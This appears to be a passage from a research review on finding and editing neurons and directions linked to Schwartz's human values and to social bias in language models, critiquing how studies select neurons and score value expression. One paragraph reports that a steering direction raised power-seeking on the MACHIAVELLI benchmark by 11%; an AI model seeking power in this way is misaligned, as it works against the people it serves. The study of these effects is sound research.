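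Han and colleagues tried both the probe direction and the difference in means. Their probes classified answers with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 0.95. They then added each direction to the residual stream while the model answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire, Schwartz's own survey, on a six-point scale. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe direction raised the target value's score by 1.72 points and the difference in means raised it by 2.41. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 0.88 and 1.45. The team used the same multiplier for both directions, which is a fair comparison only if the two vectors are equally long, and the paper doesn't mention adjusting their lengths. Even so, a direction that classifies texts almost perfectly is evidently not always the best one for changing answers.

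Yang and colleagues train their probes on a small dataset, with 100 pairs of texts per value, from *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025). When Jin, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o for sentences for and against security, the positive sentences often used words like "digital" and "financial", and 22 of their 25 most frequent words were missing from the corresponding list for the negative sentences. A probe trained on such texts might detect talk of banking rather than security. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text to express the opposite value in the same scenario and sentence structure. This reduced the number of missing words from 22 to 8, including "safe" and "secure".

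Yang and colleagues train each probe on 70 of these pairs and test it on the other 30. They keep it only if it reaches 95% accuracy, which allows at most three mistakes in 60 texts. This filter is sensible, but it doesn't determine a single direction. The residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so with only 140 training texts, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly along infinitely many directions. The test texts rule out many of these directions but leave many others.

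Han and colleagues record the model while it writes its own answers, whereas Yang and colleagues record it while it reads sentences written by GPT-4o. Different directions may be involved in recognising a value in someone else's text and in expressing it.

### Answers with and without an instruction

Han and colleagues wanted to know whether intrinsic and prompted expression work the same way inside a model. They collected 26,334 opening messages relevant to Schwartz's values from real conversations with chatbots. The model answered them both without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and with one instructing it to prioritise a particular value. The researchers prepared 500 versions of the system prompt for each value to avoid depending on one wording.

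GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time, then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each value, condition and layer, the team averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of each answer and took the difference in means between the two groups. This gives two directions per value at each layer, one intrinsic and one prompted. In Llama-3.1-8B, directions averaged over whole answers raised the target value, while directions from only the middle five tokens lowered it.

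Adding the intrinsic direction to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B raised questionnaire scores by 1.74 points on average across five languages, and adding the prompted direction raised them by 2.21. The directions also changed behaviour on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from text-based games, where the prompted direction for power increased power-seeking by 11% and the one for benevolence reduced it by 3%.

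The intrinsic and prompted directions for a value overlap. When Han and colleagues removed from each direction its component along the other, the intrinsic remainder raised scores by only 0.47 points and the prompted remainder by 1.62. This is probably because the prompted direction mixes the value with obedience. Every answer in the prompted condition follows an instruction to express the value, so the answers that express it are also the ones that obey. Consistent with this explanation, adding the part found only in the prompted direction also raises compliance with some instructions unrelated to values.

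The evidence that these directions reproduce Schwartz's circle is weaker than Han and colleagues suggest. They combined the two directions for each value into a shared one and measured how well the ten shared directions fit the theory, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. For the four broad groups, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71, but random directions scored 0.56. For the ten separate values, the scores were 0.29 and 0.23, and in Llama-3.1-8B the shared and random directions scored practically the same. Jin and colleagues also found that values from the same group tend to have similar directions, but so do some opposing values, such as security and self-direction. A neuron could therefore qualify for two values that the theory treats as conflicting.

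### Shared, intrinsic-only and prompted-only neurons

The intrinsic and prompted directions for a value define a plane. Han and colleagues find two perpendicular axes in this plane using singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors. They call the first the shared axis. It runs midway between the two value directions if those are equally long and less than 90° apart. The end of the second axis on the intrinsic side is the intrinsic-only direction, and the opposite end is the prompted-only direction.

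The selection then works as follows, for each value and layer:

1. Project each neuron's output weight onto the plane, which keeps only the part of the vector that lies in it.
2. Keep the 15% of neurons with the longest projections.
3. Measure the angle between each projection and the shared, intrinsic-only and prompted-only directions.
4. Assign the neuron to the nearest of the three if the angle is under 30°, and otherwise leave it out.

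Some neurons would pass by chance. Each group accepts projections within 30° of its direction, or 60° out of 360°. If the projections pointed in random directions, one sixth would fall in each group and half would fall in none. Chance alone would make the three groups equal, but Han and colleagues found more shared neurons than intrinsic-only or prompted-only ones at every threshold they tried. So the output weights probably favour the shared axis.

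In Qwen2.5-7B, the 15% filter would return over 2,800 neurons per layer even if output weights pointed in random directions. The residual stream has 3,584 coordinates, and in a space that large, a neuron's output weight vector would need only about 3% of its length in the plane to rank in the top 15%.

The number of shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 5,663 with a top-1% filter to 36,929 with a top-30% filter. Even the lower count must include neurons selected for several values, because 1% of the model's roughly 530,000 MLP neurons is about 5,300. Like the shares in the personality studies, these counts depend mostly on the threshold.

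The group names can also mislead, because "intrinsic-only" neurons are the ones that write to the difference between the two value directions. If the two directions are equally long and less than 90° apart, a neuron whose output weight points exactly along the intrinsic direction is less than 45° from the shared axis and more than 45° from the intrinsic-only direction. The rule will call this neuron shared or leave it out, but never call it intrinsic-only.

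Every model in the study is gated, so the label also depends on the sign convention that Gerstner and Schütze pointed out. Reversing the signs of both the linear input weight and the output weight leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, but it would turn an intrinsic-only neuron into a prompted-only one. It would also remove a shared neuron from its group, because the rule has no group for neurons whose projections point away from the shared axis.

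The length of the projection has a similar problem. Doubling the linear input weight and halving the output weight leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, but it halves the projection and could push the neuron out of the top 15%. Training may produce weights whose signs and lengths carry some information, but confirming this requires measuring the activations.

### What the selected neurons respond to

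To find out what the neurons respond to, Han and colleagues ran each model on 50,000 short excerpts from web pages. They gave GPT-4o-mini the ten excerpts that activated each neuron most and asked it to describe what they had in common. In Qwen2.5-7B, 8.7% of the selected neurons had an identifiable value-related meaning under the top-1% filter, and 5.0% did under the top-30% filter. The paper gives no figure for unselected neurons, so it's unclear whether either rate is higher than it would be for other neurons in the model.

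Some of the descriptions fit their values well. One of the top shared neurons for tradition responds to religion and religious communities, and a prompted-only neuron for security responds to warnings and threats. Others are hard to connect with any value. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three top shared neurons for achievement responds to Scorpion, a character from the Mortal Kombat video games. In Qwen2.5-7B, conformity and power have the same three top shared neurons, one of which responds to words such as "daily" and "annual". These neurons have the longest projections, so they should be the method's best cases.

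A neuron can contribute to a value without having a clear description. It may be polysemantic, or it may matter most when its activation is negative, which a list of its highest activations would miss. But the descriptions give little independent support to the claim that the selected neurons represent values, so that support has to come from experiments that change the neurons.

### Amplifying the three groups

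Han and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a fixed factor and gave the model the questionnaire again. They had selected the neurons using English answers and tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. The table shows the average change in the target value's score.

| Model | Factor | Shared | Intrinsic-only | Prompted-only | Shared, English alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
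| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | +1.44 | +0.39 | +0.86 | +1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | +0.72 | +0.47 | +0.64 | +1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.37 | +0.34 |

In the two larger models, amplifying the shared neurons had the largest effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was close to the 1.74 points from adding the whole intrinsic direction, although the strengths of the two interventions aren't comparable. In the smallest model, amplifying each of the three groups raised English scores by similar amounts, between 0.34 and 0.39 points, and lowered scores in every other language. The drop was largest in Korean, at about 1.5 points. The neurons may still contribute to values in English in this model, but their effect doesn't transfer to the other languages.

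The shared neurons may lead partly because there are more of them. If the researchers amplified every neuron in each group, they changed more neurons in the shared group. The comparison also lacks a control group of randomly chosen neurons of the same size, which matters when the amplification factor is as high as 7.

Multiplication is also imprecise for this purpose, because multiplying a shared neuron's negative activation by 7 makes its push away from the value seven times as strong. The results in the table are the net effect of pushes toward and away from the value.

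### NeVA's cosine rule

NeVA, the method of Yang and colleagues, takes the sign into account. It compares each output weight with the probe direction by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones:

sᵢ = (wᵢ · d) / (|wᵢ| |d|)

NeVA ranks the neurons in a layer by the absolute value of sᵢ and usually keeps the top 3%. Neurons with a positive cosine count as aligned with the value, and those with a negative cosine as opposed to it. In Llama-3-8B the method edits layers 11 to 26, so it selects about 430 neurons per layer and nearly 6,900 in total if the probe for every layer is accurate enough. The cosine does not depend on the length of the output weight, which avoids the rescaling problem but allows a neuron with a tiny output weight to rank as high as one with a large one.

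The four-neuron layer from earlier shows what a direction rule selects for. Its value direction is (1, 0), and its output moved 2.6 units further along that direction on the value prompt than on the opposite prompt.

| Neuron | Component along the value direction | Cosine | Contribution to the 2.6-unit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
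| D | −0.5 | −1.00 | 0.5 |

Neuron C ranks second by the length of its component, which is Han and colleagues' measure reduced to a single direction. It ranks third by the size of its cosine, well ahead of B. But C's activation never varies, so it accounts for none of the gap. ValueLocate's rule selected only B, which ranks last under both direction rules.

### The edit, case by case

Once NeVA has selected its neurons, it changes their activations while the model writes its answer. With β as the editing strength, usually 0.9, the rule is:

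new aᵢ = aᵢ × (1 + sign(aᵢ) × sign(sᵢ) × β)

This covers four cases:

| Output weight points | Activation | Multiplier at β = 0.9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the value | Positive | 1.9 | Stronger push towards the value |
| Towards the value | Negative | 0.1 | Weaker push away from it |
| Away from the value | Positive | 0.1 | Weaker push away from it |
| Away from the value | Negative | 1.9 | Stronger push towards the value |

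In each case, the edit moves the layer's output along the value direction by β|aᵢ| times the length of the neuron's component in that direction. It never moves the output backwards, unless the model is gated and the code edits only the Swish factor. The edit would then push the wrong way whenever the other factor was negative. NeVA's formula, like ValueLocate's, leaves unclear whether the edit applies only to the Swish factor.

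Suppose NeVA edits A, C and D in the toy layer on the opposite prompt, where the model would normally express the value least. The layer's output along the value direction rises from 0.6 to 2.4. Neuron C contributes 0.72 to this increase, more than A (0.45) or D (0.63), even though it played no part in distinguishing the two prompts. A successful edit therefore shows that a neuron can push an answer towards a value, but not that the model normally varies that neuron to express the value.

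NeVA works well as an editing tool. Yang and colleagues tested it on 100 questions per value, each asking the model to choose between an action that fits the value and one that doesn't. GPT-4.1-mini counted an answer as a success if it prioritised the value. For achievement, Llama-3-8B's success rate was 6% without editing and 52% with NeVA, and 98% of the edited answers were fluent. The success rate was 33% when NeVA selected 1% of neurons and 64% when it selected 5%, but selecting 5% lowered fluency to 93%. The average score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 65.7% to 64.1%.

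Part of the gain may have little to do with achievement. The judge is instructed to count any answer that weighs pros and cons as a failure, and unedited chat models tend to give such answers. An edit could therefore raise the success rate by making the model more likely to take sides.

Yang and colleagues also applied the same edit to an equal number of random neurons, which left success close to that of the unedited model. They conclude that the selected neurons play a functional role in expressing the value. The control doesn't establish this, because the two edits push the residual stream by different amounts. Even if output weights were unrelated to the value direction, the 3% of neurons with the largest cosines would have cosines about three times the average size. If their activations and the lengths of their output weights were similar to those of random neurons, editing them would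 push the residual stream about three times as far along the value direction. A better control would edit the random neurons more strongly, so that their total push along that direction was the same.

### Value leakage

The main baseline for NeVA is ConVA, the method for which Jin and colleagues built the dataset. ConVA adds the probe direction itself to the residual stream and selects no neurons. It moves each vector just far enough for the probe to report a chosen probability P₀ that the text expresses the value. With ln for the natural logarithm, the distance is:

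(ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − d · h − b) / |d|

If the probability is already above P₀, ConVA changes nothing. Jin and colleagues also use a gate, a separate classifier that switches the method off for prompts unrelated to values. The gate protects other abilities. On four MMLU subjects, Llama-2-7B scored 47.6% unedited, 27.2% with ungated ConVA and 45.5% with the gate. Yang and colleagues removed the gate so that ConVA would act on every prompt. Removing it probably made little difference to their value scores, since all the test questions concern values.

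ConVA raised success on achievement to 28%, about half of NeVA's figure. But Yang and colleagues are more interested in side effects. They define value leakage as an unintended rise in one value when the edit targets another. To compare methods, they divide each rise by the gain that the same method achieves when it targets the second value directly:

leakage ratio from i to j = (rise in j when targeting i) / (rise in j when targeting j)

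If value j falls, its leakage counts as zero. The average ratio over all 90 pairs of different values was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA. Steering towards one value with ConVA therefore raised the other values, on average, about two thirds as much as steering towards them directly. NeVA's leakage was mostly within groups of related values.

ConVA gained 22 percentage points on achievement and NeVA gained 46, so their strengths were not comparable, although Yang and colleagues describe NeVA's lower ratio as better isolation at comparable strength. If targeting another value raised achievement by 11 points under both methods, the ratio would be 0.5 for ConVA and 0.24 for NeVA, even though the side effect was the same. If achievement were typical of the ten values, the reported averages would correspond to unintended rises of about 15 points with ConVA and 18 with NeVA, so NeVA's lower ratio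 is compatible with larger side effects.

The ratio is still useful. If the intended and unintended effects shrink together as the edit gets weaker, NeVA would leak less than ConVA for the same gain. Yang and colleagues could check this with settings they have already tried. With 1% of neurons, NeVA reaches 33% on achievement, close to ConVA's 28%, so comparing leakage at that setting would be much fairer.

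## Selecting neurons by their share of a scored answer

Attribution methods use both activations, like ValueLocate, and output weights, like the direction rules. The researcher picks a number that summarises the model's answer, such as the logit margin between "acceptable" and "wrong", and estimates how much each neuron contributes to it. For value-laden answers, these methods are best developed for gender and social bias, where the answer often depends on one word.

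### Direct contributions

A model computes the logit of each word as the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that word. Let u be the vector for the first answer word minus the vector for the second. Since the residual stream is a running total, the logit margin is also a sum, and the term that belongs to neuron i is:

direct contribution = aᵢ(wᵢ · u)

This calculation is the same as the one for a neuron's contribution in the four-neuron example, except that it uses the answer direction u instead of the value direction and treats the rescaling before the last step as fixed.

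Suppose u is (1, 0) in that example, so the first coordinate is the logit margin. On the value prompt alone, C contributes more than any neuron except A, but it contributes just as much on the opposite prompt. Subtracting the opposite prompt's contributions reduces C's share to zero and gives a ranking that none of the earlier rules produced.

| Selection rule | Result in the four-neuron layer |
|---|---|
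| How often a neuron is active (ValueLocate) | B only |
| Size of the difference in activation | B, A, D, C |
| Length of the output weight along the direction | A, C, D, B |
| Size of the cosine with the direction | A and D tied, then C, B |
| Difference in contribution | A (1.5), B (0.6), D (0.5), C (0) |

*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) applies this kind of subtraction to gender bias. It compares each neuron's contribution to the word "nurse" after "A woman works as a" and after "A man works as a". One neuron in layer 19 had an activation of 3.39 on the first prompt and 0.14 on the second. But the words this neuron promotes most are all professions, so it may make other jobs more likely too, and its contribution to "nurse" alone isn't enough to tell whether it favours a stereotype.

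A neuron's direct contribution also leaves out its effects through later layers. Suppose a later layer in the example has a neuron E whose activation equals the second coordinate when that is positive, and whose output weight is (−0.2, 0). On the value prompt, B adds 0.6 to the margin directly, but it also adds 4.5 to the second coordinate, which makes E subtract 0.9 from the margin. B's total effect is therefore −0.3, so removing B would raise the margin.

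### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient takes the later layers into account. It is the rate at which the score m changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly and the rest of the model responds. Multiplying it by the difference in activation between the two prompts estimates how much of the difference in score comes from the neuron:

(aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) × ∂m/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ⁺ is the activation on the value prompt and aᵢ⁻ is the activation on the opposite prompt. With E in place, B's gradient is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and multiplying it by B's activation difference of 3 gives the correct −0.3. This method takes little compute because one forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients of all the neurons.

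A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can understate how much a neuron contributes to the score. Suppose that one neuron supplies the entire logit margin of 6 between two words, and the score is the probability of the first word when only those two compete. That probability is 99.8%, and it is saturated, meaning that a small change in the activation hardly affects it. The gradient times the activation attributes 1.5 percentage points to the neuron, but removing the neuron would lower the probability by about 50 points. Using the logit margin as the score avoids this case, but the nonlinear functions and rescaling steps inside the model can saturate too. A forum post, *do we need sparsity afterall*, reports that the effects of gradient-guided edits level off for these reasons.

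Integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, deal with saturation by averaging the gradient while the activation rises from zero to its actual level:

IGᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂aᵢ at activation αaᵢ) dα

Integrated gradients recover the full 50 points in the saturated example because, when only one neuron changes, the integral equals the score with the neuron at its actual activation minus the score with the neuron at zero. In that case, they estimate the effect of setting the neuron to zero. They also compare against zero, so in the original four-neuron example they would give C credit for 0.8 on the value prompt.

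The usual objection is the amount of computation required. Integrated gradients with 20 steps for each of the 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take more than nine million passes through the model for a single prompt, and setting each neuron to zero would take fewer. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together reduces the nine million passes to 640, but each neuron's score then depends on the activity of the others in its layer. Su and colleagues avoid attribution altogether, partly because of the computation it requires. Their objection is fair for integrated gradients, but not for plain gradients or direct contributions.

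All of these scores are approximations in practice. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) measured how altering neurons changed outputs, and compared these effects with plain gradients, integrated gradients and a score based on log probabilities. In all seven models, the paper's new estimator correlated better with the measured effects than any of the three.

### Neurons behind social bias

Integrated gradients divide a single number among neurons, so to study bias, *The Devil is in the Neurons* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied them to the gap between the probabilities of two demographic words. The paper tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, with prompts such as "The Gender of this lonely person is [MASK]". It combined 17 templates with 600 adjectives and 19 pairs of groups to make 193,800 prompts.

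To check the selection, they edited FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained to be less biased. For gender prompts with negative adjectives, setting the selected neurons to zero reduced the gap by 22.98%, and doubling their activations increased it by 29.05%. Editing random neurons had little effect. Some reduction was expected, because integrated gradients estimate how much zeroing a neuron changes this same gap. The formula also takes the absolute value of the gap, so a neuron can score highly by widening it in either direction, even against a stereotype.

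Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the method to current chat models and tested it on a different task. They selected neurons using fill-in prompts in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, such as a blank followed by "are always too sensitive about things", where the stereotyped answer is "Women" and the alternative is "Men". Their formula keeps the sign of the gap between the two answers, so only neurons that push towards the stereotype score highly.

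For comparison, they also counted how often each neuron was active on texts with different kinds of bias and on neutral Wikipedia text. They kept the neurons that were active mainly on one kind of biased text, which is similar to ValueLocate's rule. They then set each method's neurons to zero and gave the models multiple-choice questions about two people. The context was too vague to favour either person, so the correct answer was "unknown".

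| Model | Bias score, unedited | Neurons selected by activity set to zero | Neurons selected by integrated gradients set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Integrated gradients outperformed the frequency method in every model, by a large margin in Llama. This result is better evidence than the reduction in FairBERTa because the test questions differ from the prompts used for selection. However, the two methods differed in the text they compared as well as in their selection rules. The frequency method compared stereotyped sentences with Wikipedia, so it could select neurons that respond to informal writing. The gradient method compared two words in the same blank, which removes most differences in style.

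The bias score has a weakness too. Gamboa and colleagues compute it as follows:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

The stereotyped share counts only the answers that name one of the two people. The score falls to zero if the model learns to answer "unknown", but also if it picks between the two people at random. A drop in the score from 0.47 to 0.07 could therefore mean either that Llama became fairer or that it became worse at reading the question.

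### Neurons that every answer needs

In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) selected neurons using CommonWords, their set of 500 everyday words in sentences such as "The nurse is a woman" and "The nurse is a man". They measured each neuron's direct contribution as the increase in an answer word's log probability when they added the neuron's output to the residual stream at its own layer. They call the highest-scoring neurons "value neurons", a term unrelated to human values. They also looked for earlier neurons that act through attention layers, by checking how well each neuron's output weight matched the inputs of important attention units.

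Some of the neurons Yu and Ananiadou found in Llama-7B have a clear connection with gender. One in layer 20 promotes "herself", "mother" and "woman", and its activation was 1.09 after "The nurse is a" and −0.03 after "The guard is a". Two others, in layer 2, ranked in the top ten for gender bias across 1,000 sentences but had no clear connection with gender, and responded to the marker that opens every text. When the researchers set only these two neurons to zero, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5% on reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic.

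Attribution scores alone can't filter out such neurons. A neuron that the model needs for every answer also contributes to biased ones, and averaging over more biased sentences doesn't lower its score. The pair therefore added a filter. They started with 150 candidates, including attention units, and discarded those that mattered at the opening marker. They then set each remaining candidate to zero in turn, measured the effect on both gender bias and arithmetic, and kept 50.

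The table compares their filtered set with two unfiltered sets of 50 neurons in Llama-7B. "Direct" labels MLP neurons selected by direct contribution. LPIP is an earlier method of theirs that also selects the early neurons.

| Test | Unedited | Direct | LPIP | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet (higher is less biased) | 58.5 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 61.6 |
| WinoGender gap (lower is less biased) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
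| Science questions (% correct) | 70.7 | 70.5 | 25.4 | 70.5 |
| Arithmetic (% correct) | 51.9 | 52.0 | 2.0 | 52.0 |

LPIP scored best of the three on the bias tests, but it also ruined the model. A model that can barely tell one sentence from another has little preference between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences, so it can score as unbiased because it is damaged. Removing the neurons with the largest direct contributions did no harm but hardly changed the bias. Removing the filtered set reduced bias modestly and left the model's other abilities intact, including answering science questions, which were not used in the filtering.

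ValueLocate outscored several attribution baselines, including LPIP, on Schwartz's values. Outscoring LPIP is weak evidence about attribution in general, because a version of LPIP with a simple filter behaves very differently.

### Comparing the selection methods

Evidence from outside the study of bias also suggests that gradients identify influential neurons better than activations do. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight scoring methods on a million prompts, taking the top five neurons per layer. It groups these neurons into communities, tests the communities by intervening on them, and measures how many prompts they cover. All the gradient-based scores covered substantially more prompts than the three scores based on activations alone. Coverage was highest when the score multiplied activation by gradient, with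 the first 10,000 communities covering 9.94% of prompts. These tests used ordinary next-word prediction, so they support using gradients in general but don't show that the same ranking holds for values. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* likewise reports that, for factual knowledge, the neurons a study identifies depend on which internal signal it uses.

Han and colleagues compared three ways of selecting value neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. They selected 100 neurons by gradient, 100 by their own projection rule and 100 by activation frequency, steered with each set at a strength of 3, and measured the change in questionnaire scores in several languages. This is fairer than ValueLocate's comparisons because each method gets the same number of neurons and the same steering strength. The edits still differ in size, since amplifying neurons with large activations or long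 output weight vectors changes the residual stream more. Because the steering multiplies activations, it also favours neurons that are already active on the questionnaire.

### Why one word is a poor score for a value

Attribution works best when the answer is one word, as with "Women" or "Men", or the moral verdicts that Liga and Yu studied. Advice about a career or an ailing parent has no such word. Scoring the name of the value or a closely related word instead can mislead, because an answer can contain that word without expressing the value. Han and colleagues sorted answers by whether they express achievement, and the word "achievements" appears in both groups. An answer that expresses the value advises a user who wants a higher salary to seek promotions and "quantify achievements". An answer that does not express it reassures a user that personal worth "isn't defined by output, achievements,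 or busyness".

Scoring neurons by their attribution to the word "achievement" would also tend to find those that make the model repeat words from its instructions, and overlook those that shift its advice in less obvious ways. When Han and colleagues steered a model towards achievement with the prompted direction, the most frequent words in its answers included "achievement", "growth" and "goals", whereas with the intrinsic direction they included "work", "project" and "high".

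The position of the word also matters. In Qwen2.5-7B, an intrinsic direction computed from just the first five tokens of each answer raised questionnaire scores by 2.10 points, close to the 2.43 points from whole answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, directions from the first five tokens lowered scores by 0.12 points and directions from the last five lowered them by 1.34, while directions from whole answers raised them by 1.42. A score taken at the first word of an answer might therefore work fairly well in one model and fail in another.

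One alternative is to score a whole answer by taking the log probability of a prepared answer that supports the value and subtracting that of one that opposes it. This score has a gradient, but it depends on every difference in wording between the two answers, and the model might never write either of them. Another alternative is to average a probe's output over the answer, but this score has the same weaknesses as the probe's direction. The ratings that language-model judges give to finished answers are even harder to divide among neurons, because the model has to generate words before the judge can read them, and a small change in an activation usually doesn't change those words.

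## Measuring the values that a model expresses

Once researchers have selected value neurons, they change them and check whether the model's answers express the value more or less than before. The result depends on how they score the answers, so the same intervention can look strong on one measure and weak, or even counterproductive, on another.

### Five kinds of measure

Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person, such as a woman who wants to be rich and own expensive things. The model picks one of six answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". A high rating on this example item counts towards the value "power". The score for each value is the average rating across its items.

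Researchers can also let the model write freely, for example in reply to a user who wants a higher salary. A second language model, the judge, then rates how strongly the answer expresses a value. Su and colleagues use G-EVAL, which averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5, the score is 4.4.

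In pairwise comparison, a judge compares the unedited and edited models' answers to the same dilemma. In one dilemma from Han and colleagues, Emily leads a software team close to a deadline and has to decide whether to ask Jake, who has problems at home, to work extra hours. The judge picks the answer that expresses benevolence more strongly or declares a tie. The judge's printed instructions always put the unedited model's answer first. Unless the code swaps the order, a judge with a slight preference for the second answer would inflate every intervention's win rate.

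*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, Reddit or an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question, and 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts. A reply became a test item for a value if people who scored higher on that value in Schwartz's questionnaire also tended to rate the reply higher. The model being tested rates the replies for similarity to its own thoughts in the same way. The benchmark also covers personality traits. For example, an item about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend measures agreeableness.

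In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 5,200 combinations of reply and value for links, with about 46 raters for each reply. Of these, 549 passed the cut-off, but some of the links are probably accidental, because about 4% of the combinations, or roughly 220, would pass even if no reply were related to any value. The benchmark as a whole still carries information about people. When the team split the raters into groups, links estimated from some people predicted which replies the others identified with.

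The last measure, the logit margin that Liga and Yu used, needs no judge. After "Lying to save lives is", a margin of 2 means that "acceptable" is about 7.4 times as probable as "wrong". The margin detects very small effects, but it compares the two words even when the model will probably write neither. It also depends on the wording of the prompt, including whether "morally" appears.

### One intervention, two formats

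Han and colleagues tested the same value directions on the questionnaire and on a free-answer version of it, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. In Qwen2.5-7B, the intrinsic direction raised the questionnaire score by 1.74 points, or 35% of the scale's range, and the free-answer score by 0.98 points, or 10% of the range. The prompted direction moved the questionnaire score by 44% of the range and the free-answer score by 10%. Different starting scores may explain part of the gap between the two tests.

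In Llama-3.1-8B, steering sometimes raised the value's score in one format but not in the other. At a steering strength of 4, the prompted directions lowered Chinese questionnaire scores by 1.71 points but raised Chinese free-answer scores by 0.52.

The questionnaire results are probably also somewhat inflated, because Han and colleagues used the questionnaire to choose which layer to steer. The dilemmas and the Value Portrait items are a more independent test because they played no part in that choice.

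### How well judges agree

To check their judge, GPT-4o-mini, Han and colleagues compared it with three human annotators on 300 items. The overall agreement of 91.5% ranged from 85% for self-direction to 98% for universalism. The annotators' agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

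Judges agreed much less on the dilemmas, where the verdict is a win, a tie or a loss. When Han and colleagues repeated the comparisons with three other judge models, kappa across the judges was 0.44 for the intrinsic directions and 0.43 for the prompted ones. If the three verdicts were equally common, a kappa of 0.44 would mean two judges agree on about 63% of comparisons. The trends were similar with every judge, so the averages are more reliable than the individual verdicts.

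Averaging over thousands of dilemmas removes random errors, but not a bias that the judges share or one that enters the experiment twice. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to sort the answers from which they computed the value directions and to judge the steered answers. If its criteria for power are slightly off, the directions will reflect those criteria, and it will give high scores to steered answers that meet them.

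Agreement with annotators is also limited evidence, because annotators report which value a text seems to express. Han, Choi and colleagues took texts from two datasets with value labels and asked people how similar the texts were to their own thoughts. Only 5% of the labels in one dataset and 10% in the other matched the values of the people who identified with the texts. So an answer that sounds benevolent to a judge may not be one that benevolent people would give.

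### When the score is already high

Interventions tend to raise a value less when the model already expresses it strongly. The unedited answer to Emily's dilemma already suggests flexible hours for Jake and a later deadline if possible. The steered answer says outright that Emily should not ask for extra hours, but the unedited answer left little room for improvement. Across several models, Han and colleagues found that the baseline questionnaire score correlated with the gain from steering at −0.66 for intrinsic directions and −0.74 for prompted ones. They attribute this to a ceiling effect.

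The explanation is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. A gain is the final score minus the baseline, so a high baseline automatically lowers it. If the baseline and final scores were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation between baseline and gain would be −0.71, about what the team found.

It would be more informative to report the share of the available room that an intervention uses:

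(final score − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

Researchers can measure a gain as a share of the distance left to the top of the six-point scale, so that a rise from 5 to 5.5 and a rise from 2 to 4 both count as half. They can also try to lower the score, which has further to fall when the baseline is high. Without such checks, a small gain for benevolence doesn't show that the neurons selected for it matter less than those selected for power.

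### Stated values and choices

A questionnaire records how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it advises people. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. In one, a parent is upset that a former partner plans to take their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend's house to play on a bouncy castle. The model chooses among four actions, such as insisting on being consulted in future or focusing on how much the boy will enjoy the day. Each action is written to express a different value.

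Across ten models, questionnaire scores and choices had an average correlation of only 0.32. The correlation for 47 people was 0.41, so a weak link is not unique to language models. Rewording the prompt changed questionnaire scores by an average of 9.3% and choices by 2.5%.

Choices are not necessarily a better measure of values, though. All ten models had almost identical patterns of choices, with correlations of at least 0.99, and the average pattern for people was equally close to the models' average. This may be because actions written to express some values are better advice than actions written to express others. If so, a neuron edit might have to be very strong to change the choices.

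Song and colleagues found a similar gap without using multiple choice. They measured the probabilities that eight open-weight models assigned to the Value Portrait replies, and used them to rank the ten values. Rankings from two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire correlated at 0.74, but rankings from the longer version correlated at only 0.31 with those from the reply probabilities. The researchers suggest that the questionnaire's wording reveals what it measures. Models could often identify the value behind a questionnaire item (an F1 score of 0.69) but almost never the value or trait behind a Value Portrait item (0.09). Rewording the questionnaire to hide the values made answers to items about the same value less consistent, but only in five of the eight models.

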